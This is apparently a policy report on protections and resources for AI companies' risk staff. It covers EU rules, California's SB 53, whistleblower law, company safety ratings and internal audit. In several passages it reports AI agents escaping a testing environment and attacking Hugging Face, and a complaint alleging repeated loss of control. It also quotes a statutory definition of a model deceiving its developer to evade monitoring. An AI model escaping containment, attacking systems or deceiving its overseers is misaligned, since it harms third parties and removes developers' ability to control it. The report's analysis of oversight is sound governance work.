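Any such case may depend on the AI Act's research exemption. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed in October whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Evaluators often find emergent risks before anyone proposes a release, so if the exemption covers internal testing, the regulator may have little authority during the period when a warning would be most useful.

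The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. Signatories commit to reporting a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, 2026).

### Whom SB 53 protects

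SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. Its special protections are for "covered employees", whom the statute defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

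- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or damage to property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

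A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

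Under SB 53, a covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk is putting the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger. They can also report a breach of the law's main part, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own published safety framework. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists.

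California's AI safety law protects covered employees who report breaches of the law, even if no one was hurt or at risk. For example, a covered employee can report that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework to run. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overlooks such reports when it argues that the law protects employees only when a problem has already hurt someone or could cause a catastrophe.

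A stronger criticism is that the law covers too few people. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that the law excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that organisations hired to evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. OpenAI has since invited four such organisations to work on its premises, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings could stop working with it.

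California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the definition if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law. The attorney general has a hotline for such reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But these employees must identify a law that the company may have broken, and an emergent risk may not involve a violation.

### The internal channel, remedies and penalties

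A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these problems anonymously inside the company, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief to make a report. The company must update that person every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Such updates would have addressed a complaint at Boeing, where employees often never learned what had happened to their reports.

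The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Directors therefore receive more than a manager's summary. A company may tell its directors about an urgent concern sooner.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but she must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, demotion or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This rule would help employees like Boeing's certifying staff, whose managers could lower their pay rankings for reasons that were hard to disprove.

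A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Before granting this order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Luskin notes that SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages, so employees may have to argue in court over what else they can recover.

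California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain misleading statements, fails to report a critical safety incident or violates its own framework. These penalties do not cover retaliation, so employees would normally have to bring those cases themselves. The maximum penalty is also much lower than the EU's.

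SB 53 does not require a company to give risk staff any particular resources. The company must describe in its framework the internal governance that ensures it carries out the framework, but it decides what that governance involves. If the framework includes a promise of computing power, the company must keep that promise. If OpenAI had made its 20% promise in a framework under SB 53, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for breaking it.

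This also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can later weaken the framework, but they must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### California's case against OpenAI

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53, and that the law's reporting duty did not cover it. The attack hurt nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the omission was a mistake. He had also written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53.

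California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served it with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

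Some of the allegations concern the steps that risk staff depend on. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from the testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims.

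For risk staff, it matters whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them. If nobody noticed them, OpenAI needed better monitoring or more people to study the results. If employees noticed and their managers carried on, the failure was in escalating the concern or deciding how to respond, and more computing power would not have helped. Internal messages could show which happened, but the state complains that OpenAI has so far given it mostly public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

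California has not yet published figures on how employees use SB 53. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make, using anonymised and combined data. A low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean that companies had few problems, that they resolved them internally, or that few employees were covered.

### New York's RAISE Act and EU whistleblower law

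New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's SB 53 in most respects. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the laws in New York, California and Illinois. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

The RAISE Act has no special protection for AI employees. New York's general labour law may partly make up for this, because it protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Workers do not have to show that dozens of people could die, and the law also covers former employees and independent contractors.

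The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. If a worker suffers harm at work after making a report, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

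The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including likely future ones, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. It also takes effect through the national laws of member states, so an evaluator whose contract and workplace are in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it to challenge her dismissal, though she may be able to send the AI Office a confidential report.

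### An example of a diffuse risk

Suppose an evaluator works in San Francisco for a large developer that has signed the EU Code. She compares two versions of a chatbot and finds that the new one discourages users from seeking advice from anyone else in 3% of long conversations, up from 1% in the old version. The chatbot has 50 million long conversations a month, so the new version would do this in a million more of them. Nobody is known to have died, and she cannot say how much harm the change causes. To find out, she wants two colleagues, access to conversation records and a month of computing time. The company plans to release the new version everywhere next week.

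| Question | EU rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company investigate? | Yes, if this could be a systemic risk | Only if its own framework requires it |
| Must it provide resources? | Yes, an "appropriate" amount | No |
| Does she have a protected way to report? | Probably, if she suspects a breach of EU law and a member state's law covers her job | Only if she is a covered employee reporting a covered problem |
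| Can she delay the release? | No | No |

The EU rules suit this risk better. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that signatories must always consider, and a million conversations could meet the required scale. The company would have to consider wider dangers to public health even if it argued that it never meant to manipulate anyone. If her results seriously weakened its argument that the model's risks were acceptable, it would have to update the model report it sends to the AI Office.

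Under the Code, serious harm to one person's mental health can be a reportable incident even if nobody dies, and the company must report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

But the company decides how much investigation is appropriate. It could give her one colleague and a week, write down its reasons and release the chatbot on time. The AI Office would then have to show that this was inadequate, perhaps months later. The company would find a refusal hardest to defend if it had formally assigned her to assess manipulation, so staff have good reason to get their responsibilities in writing.

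An evaluator who studies users' wellbeing may not count as a covered employee under SB 53. Even if she also tests for catastrophic risks, harm from a model's bad advice does not fit the law's definition of such a risk. Suppose a million conversations each led someone to lose $1,500 through a decision that a friend would have talked them out of. The losses would total $1.5 billion, but they would come from a million separate events instead of the single incident the law requires. Bad advice also isn't a weapon, a crime the model commits without human oversight, or an escape from control.

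In California, a risk employee's best route for reporting a concern is the part of SB 53 that covers breaches of the law. If the company promised in its published framework to review unexpected behaviour before each release, and it skips that review, the employee can report the omission without proving harm. If the company made no such promise, the employee may have to use the state's general whistleblower law, for example by arguing that the company misled consumers about the product's safety.

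These rules give her an incentive to describe the problem as worse than she knows it to be. If she said the model was manipulating people to escape its developer's control, her account would be closer to the statutory definition but would go beyond her evidence. Colleagues who noticed the exaggeration might then dismiss the real finding.

### Vague duties and precise duties

A common objection to duties like the EU's is that they produce paperwork. A company can nearly always write a memo explaining why its resources were "appropriate", and the American aviation rule's requirement for a "clear statement" about resources has the same weakness. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the most demanding duties for relying on companies' own declarations. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results.

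Supporters of the flexible standard can reply that fixed amounts would also work poorly. A fifth of computing power might be too much for one company and too little for another, and a company could meet the quota by counting routine work as safety research. A regulator could keep the flexible standard and ask each company for a few facts that can be compared across companies, such as how many requests for computing power it refused and how long risk staff waited for an answer. The regulator would still need enough specialists to recognise a poor explanation.

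The opposite objection to SB 53 is that a precise list misses whatever legislators did not foresee. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection. It happened in the law's first year and was closely related to a danger that legislators had named, but it did too little damage to fall under the reporting duty.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. In this view, legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, so SB 53 lets companies design their own practices while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence that legislators can use to write better laws. This approach is reasonable when little is known, but it works only if the government receives evidence about unfamiliar risks, and the law's definitions exclude some of that evidence.

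SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident or covered employee, which determine whether the law protects an employee worried about an unfamiliar risk.

A precise law has one advantage for staff, because they need to know before they speak whether it will protect them. Legislators could keep this advantage by setting exact procedures and deadlines while covering a wide range of concerns. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closer to this. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation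 in good faith, with no minimum death toll or financial loss.

Companies would probably receive more mistaken reports under such a law and have more trouble keeping trade secrets. Even so, a broader law may be politically possible. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* found that protecting whistleblowers had caused less controversy than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047, for example, approved of SB 53. But Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators still weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

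## How AI companies are assessed by outside raters and internal auditors

Safety frameworks and laws describe what AI companies should do for their risk staff, but someone has to check whether the companies do it. Outside raters rely on published documents, press reports and answers that companies volunteer, so they can tell more easily whether a company has made a commitment than whether it has kept it. Internal auditors could also read refused requests, private messages and records of decisions, but few companies' frameworks mention internal auditors.

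### SaferAI's scores for published frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The total gives equal weight to risk identification, analysis, reduction and governance. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

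A company can receive 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 75% means it covers the subject in substantial detail with minor gaps. The raters gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider", because nobody can tell whether a company has broken such a promise.

Most companies scored very low on the criteria that matter most to risk staff:

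| Criterion | Median | Highest score | What earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each key risk | 10% | Microsoft, 75% | Senior executives with delegated authority over risk |
| An executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 0% | Anthropic, 75% | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| People who can challenge management | 10% | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | An advisory group, a governance board, and interviews with engineers |
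| Internal audit | 0% | Microsoft, 50% | A statement that internal auditors cover the framework |
| External audit | 10% | G42, 90% | A promise of yearly audits |
| Risk culture | 10% | NVIDIA, 75% | Safety drills and attention to risk in daily work |
| A search for unknown risks | 0% | Amazon, 10% | A hint that red teaming may reveal new risks |

The last criterion bears most directly on emergent risks. For full marks, a company would have to commit to an open-ended search before release, describe the time, resources and access that the searchers get, and explain why these are adequate. Meta did better on a related criterion, which covers new risks that appear after release. The company describes workshops for finding these risks and a way to add new kinds of risk to its assessments. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs, which is an easy way to learn what staff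 have already noticed.

A company that copied the best provision from each rival would score 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. This gap is much wider than in the other three subjects. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance lags because companies have not adopted methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. But governance promises are also easy to write, and the researchers acknowledge that companies with less advanced models may make ambitious ones because they face less pressure to carry them out.

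SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it rated, G42's, which came second for governance with 38%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

### How the raters scored executive risk officers

Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on having an executive risk officer, and three scored 25%. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, G42 mentions several similar roles, and Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties its framework does not clearly define.

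Anthropic scored 75% because its policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer specific duties, including one on resources. The raters could not tell whether the officer was meant to make risk decisions or to challenge the people who made them. They assessed only the framework and could not consider who held the post, so Anthropic lost no marks for combining the post with other senior jobs.

This criterion accounts for only about 0.8% of the total score, because it makes up a sixth of a group of criteria, that group makes up a fifth of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. Anthropic's 75% on this criterion therefore added roughly 0.6 of a point to its overall 34%. A company that appointed a powerful risk officer and changed nothing else would gain less than one point, so the individual criteria are more informative about risk staff than the total.

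### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected company documents, research papers, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent companies a survey. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

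For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure, so the grades are better evidence about protection from retaliation than about budgets or the authority to stop work. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero for investigating reports and checking that their reporting systems work.

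Reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of information about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found too little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. Both observations are correct but don't help much, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether staff are afraid to complain or have no need to.

The index covers decision-making, risk officers and audit under safety frameworks, a separate area in which Anthropic received a B− and xAI a D. The institute based that area on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. Agreement between the institute and SaferAI about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies. The institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had revised their frameworks.

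Some indicators also measure a company's relations with the raters or its views on policy. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both affect the company's overall grade but not its governance grade.

### What companies disclosed about their safety teams

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. One question asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and estimate how many full-time technical staff each had.

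| Company | Teams named | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects under two leaders | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |

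Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting a team of ten or more people. That team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so it may have little time for a risk that nobody has identified.

Companies may have fair reasons to keep these numbers private. They compete for the same researchers, and a count is easy to misread because one company may classify an engineer who builds content filters as safety staff while another does not. But without figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a team named in the survey has five people or two hundred.

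A headcount would also leave out most of what risk staff need. For example, it would not have shown that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips. The question about teams did not cover computing power or budgets.

Lists of teams can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI listed Preparedness first among its subteams and named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of Safety Systems, but a reorganisation that summer soon made its answer outdated.

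Answers on other subjects were only slightly more informative. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". Companies that chose this option were supposed to list what was still missing, but neither did. OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, about a year after publishing it, but did not say which parts were incomplete.

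Z.ai gave the most reassuring answers about emergencies, saying it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and had held a full live drill in the past year. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review and approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had replaced the names with "appropriate governance function" and rated its governance at 12%, third-lowest of the twelve. The index's reviewers read a newer version from April 2026 and still could not tell which body could halt a release independently of executives.

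Outsiders cannot check whether the right people approved a Google DeepMind release if the company has not said who those people are. Its staff may know which body decides, and its statement that it has fully implemented the framework could be true, since almost any internal committee would satisfy the wording.

The two raters reached very different results for xAI from the same August 2025 framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic. They credited its statements about risk, its promise to protect whistleblowers and its suggestion that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade for governance, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

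This does not prove that xAI has no such team, because the company answered earlier surveys but not the 2026 one. But its framework does not specify who decides on a release, and it leaves room for a model's benefits to outweigh a dangerous test result. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. The case shows that a company can score well for culture on the basis of its written promises.

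Meta's framework contains a more specific promise of resources than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough people, money and computing power to assess and reduce risks. Employees can report problems anonymously, and the framework protects those who do so in good faith. One weakness is that the recipients of these reports include the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases.

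The index's reviewers thought Meta's conduct undermined its whistleblowing policy. They cited the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other cases of suppressing dissent, and gave Meta a D+ for governance. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably care more about how the company treated the last person who did than about what the policy promises.

The companies answered the survey before the reviewers graded them, so their answers are not replies to these criticisms.

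### What internal auditors could see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices an AI company would face in creating an audit team that reports to its board. It notes that outside checks mostly cover particular models or certifiable security standards. It finds little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or on whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

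An auditor could work at three levels:

- **Models:** whether tests detect dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful answers
- **Systems:** whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use
- **Governance:** whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether anyone can escalate a concern

Governance audits cost the least and disrupt the least work, and their findings stay accurate longest because committees change less often than models do. But a company can pass one while its technical controls fail. Staff at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, kept risk registers and had procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but they had not fixed known security flaws. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the three levels of audit.

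At each level, auditors ask whether a control is well designed and whether it operates in practice. The expert panel at Boeing asked similar questions, but it needed an act of Congress to gain access and disbanded afterwards. Internal auditors already have a right of access that can include incident records, test results, system logs and interviews with staff. At OpenAI in April 2025, an internal auditor, unlike an outside rater, could have compared the Slack discussion of sycophancy with the evidence that reached the people who approved the GPT-4o update.

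Auditors also follow up on their findings. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes conversations before investigators can work out what caused an incident. The auditors recommend keeping the conversations longer, managers respond with a plan and a date, and a named person becomes responsible for carrying out the plan. The auditors later ask for evidence that the work is complete.

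### Who should do the audits

In-house auditors know the company and can read its most sensitive files without those files leaving it. However, outsiders may doubt their independence, and an auditor who recently worked on a safety team might have to judge controls they designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period in such cases.

An outside audit firm looks more independent than an in-house team and can start sooner. But the company must share secrets with the firm, which may also hope to sell it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues think an AI company would have the most flexibility with a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. Companies can change their arrangements as they grow. Monzo, a British bank, relied entirely on outside auditors in 2018 and was doing most of the work itself by 2024.

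Specialists brought in to assess a company may not see the evidence themselves. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions, rather than on inspecting the sensitive material directly. Gomez and colleagues discuss several ways to give auditors safer access, such as a secure room or access that expires after a set time.

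### Limits of internal audit

Audits are slow compared with AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audits its release decisions once a year could release three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Internal audit can show that a company handled past warnings badly, but it is unlikely to help an employee who is worried about an imminent release.

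Internal audit is better suited to known risks than to emergent ones. Auditors usually plan their year from a register of risks, and the sample register in one proposal lists familiar ones, such as model theft or help with building weapons. An emergent risk will not be on such a list. Auditors could instead examine how the company looks for new risks, for example by asking who has time for open-ended testing and what happened to the last five strange results.

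Reporting to the board helps only if directors are willing to act. Gomez and colleagues also base their proposal on practice in other industries and present no results from an AI company that has tried it.

Some outside audits are planned, but they may not cover the hardest questions. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review will not judge "substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could check whether leaders received a warning on time, but not whether they were right to dismiss it.

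### Indicators that auditors could check

A few internal figures would be better evidence of the position of a company's risk staff than a list of team names. The figures proposed below are based on what went wrong at NASA, Boeing, OpenAI and the banks. Nobody has tested them, and a company could game every one.

| Indicator | Step | How a company could game it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff hours spent looking for risks that have no test | Noticing | Relabel routine testing as open-ended work | Ask what new questions or tests resulted |
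| Share of requested computing power that risk staff received within a week | Investigating | Discourage large requests | Report the amounts requested and received |
| Pay and promotion of people who raised concerns, compared with similar colleagues | Escalating | Punish people in other ways, such as unwanted reassignments | Interview them confidentially, including after they leave |
| Days from the first written warning to a decision | Escalating and deciding | Start the clock late, or dismiss warnings quickly | Report the longest delay and the reasons for each decision |
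| Number of overrides, and of recommendations to delay | Deciding | Press risk staff to soften their advice first | Compare early drafts with the final advice |
| Share of promised repairs that someone else verified by the original deadline | Checking | Promise something vague | Record at the start what would count as finished |

The share of requested computing power that a company grants is easy to misread. Suppose risk staff ask for 1,000 units one year and receive 600, or 60%. They conclude that large requests are pointless, so the next year they ask for 500 and receive 450. The share has risen to 90%, but they have a quarter less computing power. The share can also look low when staff get all they need, if they ask for twice that amount because they expect managers to halve every request.

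Averages can hide the slowest decisions. If a company resolves nine minor warnings in two days each but takes 90 days to resolve one that threatens a launch, the median is two days and the mean is about 11. The company should therefore report separately on warnings that would delay a product, since its managers have the most reason to put those off.

A low number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself, because it may mean that leaders respect their risk staff or that the staff have stopped recommending anything unwelcome. If risk staff recommended eight delays and leaders rejected two, the staff clearly felt able to object. If there were no overrides and no recommended delays in a year of frequent releases, auditors would have reason to interview the staff. A few overrides are not necessarily a bad sign, since risk staff can be wrong. If leaders record their reasons, others can judge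 the decisions later.

Some of these figures should stay inside the company. If only four people raised serious concerns in a year, their average pay rise would mean little statistically, and publishing it could identify them. Auditors could give the board the individual cases and publish only the totals. Managers would also be less tempted to manipulate the figures if their bonuses did not depend on them.

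All the indicators depend on the company recording warnings, which managers at Boeing did not do consistently. Auditors can test this by collecting, say, 20 warnings from chat messages and interviews and looking for each one in the official log. If only eight are there, the log has missed 60% of the sample, and the company's average time to a decision excludes those cases.

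## Separate safety teams or safety work inside product teams

Organisations disagree about where to put risk staff. NASA pays its technical authorities from outside the programmes they check. By contrast, when Microsoft laid off an AI ethics team in 2023, it defended the decision by saying that it had broken up its central ethics team and moved individual members into product teams, according to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research.

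A separate safety team has its own managers and budget and reviews products that others build, while embedded safety staff belong to the team that builds the product. Some argue that neither arrangement is secure on its own, because the leaders who set it up can also undo it. They want laws or regulators to impose duties on organisations.

### Practitioner studies from 2019 to 2022

Much of the evidence comes from people who work on "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on unfairness, loss of privacy and other harms from AI products. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed such people when few companies had formal roles for them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked staff at large technology companies what obstacles they faced. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied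 software engineers, most of whom had no official ethics role.

| Study | Who took part | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people in 19 organisations | Late 2019 | Most organisations acted only under outside pressure; 14 people worked alone and 11 volunteered their time |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, 21 of them with experience of responsible AI | Around 2022 | Ethics staff could not require changes before a launch and relied on persuasion |
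| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Survey from May to August 2022 | Engineers noticed problems but often lacked the power to fix them |

In several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, leaders created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release. Some of these volunteers risked their own promotion. One former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a product launch.

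None of these samples represents the whole industry. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their results do not measure how common such concerns are. A later survey suggests they are not rare. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers, surveyed in 2024, had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though they may not have warned anyone about it.

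Responsible-AI work has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 practitioner studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs and more established procedures, such as regular tests for unfair treatment of different groups. Yet more than 120 of the papers, including recent ones, mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

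That count shows how often researchers heard the complaint, not the number of companies where it is justified. Most of the studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so they provide much better evidence about obstacles than about which arrangement works best. They also deal mainly with harms that researchers have already named. Someone who notices a risk that has no name or test would probably find it harder to win support.

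### The case for a separate team

Embedded staff tend to inherit the product team's goals. The embedded staff Rakova and colleagues interviewed often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. These measures can make a harmful feature look successful if it keeps people coming back, as flattery did at OpenAI. Deng and colleagues add that responsible-AI staff often work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set, which leaves time for only superficial checks.

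Personal ties can also discourage objections. Some engineers told Widder and colleagues that a friendly boss made it harder to raise a concern. One found it easier to escalate his concern when he worked remotely and felt less attached to his manager. A reviewer from another department already has some of that distance from the product team's manager.

Staff who work close to a problem do not necessarily have influence over it. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports on a workshop where Melissa Valentine, a Stanford researcher, described data scientists who worked closely with users. The data scientists had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on methods of analysis they considered important.

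A separate team can also bring scarce expertise together. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their product, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. A specialist would be more likely to catch that mistake.

The strongest argument for a separate safety team, when the risks are emergent, is that it can see several products at once. Suppose one product team lets an AI assistant read a user's email and another lets it make payments. Each feature may pass its own team's tests, but together they could allow a stranger's email to trigger a payment. Neither team has a clear reason to test the combination unless somebody is responsible for looking at both features.

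A small central team, however, cannot look at everything. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. Ethics staff elsewhere spent more time with product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not. A separate team can therefore end up checking the most careful product teams most closely.

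### The case for embedded staff

Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a major change would delay the launch. People Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when product teams consulted them while a product was still an idea. Safety staff embedded in a product team are already present at that stage.

*Making the Right Thing* (2025) offers some evidence that early discussion can change decisions. Practitioners compared several ideas for AI products, considering commercial goals and ethical risks together, and rejected some mainly for ethical reasons. An idea is easier to drop before anyone has built it. But a risk that appears only when millions of people use a product will not come up in a discussion of ideas, so embedded staff need to keep watching for new risks after launch.

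Being close to a problem sometimes lets embedded engineers fix it, if their managers agree. One engineer told Widder and colleagues about an error in software that simulated construction cranes. Recent crane accidents had made everyone nervous, and the company investigated and traced the error to a data-entry mistake. In another job, the same engineer objected to rounding location coordinates in a way that would have denied some people insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check, but the client refused, and his manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work.

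Central rules can also seem irrelevant to the people who have to follow them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research inside a technology organisation that had a central governance team. The researchers planned to improve the team's templates, checklists and audits, but after observing meetings in 2023 they concluded that developers' resistance to using them was a more pressing problem. The study covered one organisation and included only five formal interviews, but Ali and colleagues found something similar. Some product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even when the product team understood the model better.

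Embedded staff are well placed to notice a problem early, while a separate team is better placed to escalate it without fear of the product manager. A company could combine the two arrangements by placing risk staff in product teams while a central team controls their pay, promotion and budget. Rakova and colleagues found early versions of this, in which responsible-AI staff worked inside product groups while also working across them or closely with legal and policy teams. For the combination to work, the risk staff must answer to the central team in practice. At Boeing, some engineers still answered to their old supervisors after the company had officially moved them.

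### The case for duties imposed from outside

Leaders can weaken either arrangement without abolishing it. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up relationships that ethics staff had spent months building. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried.

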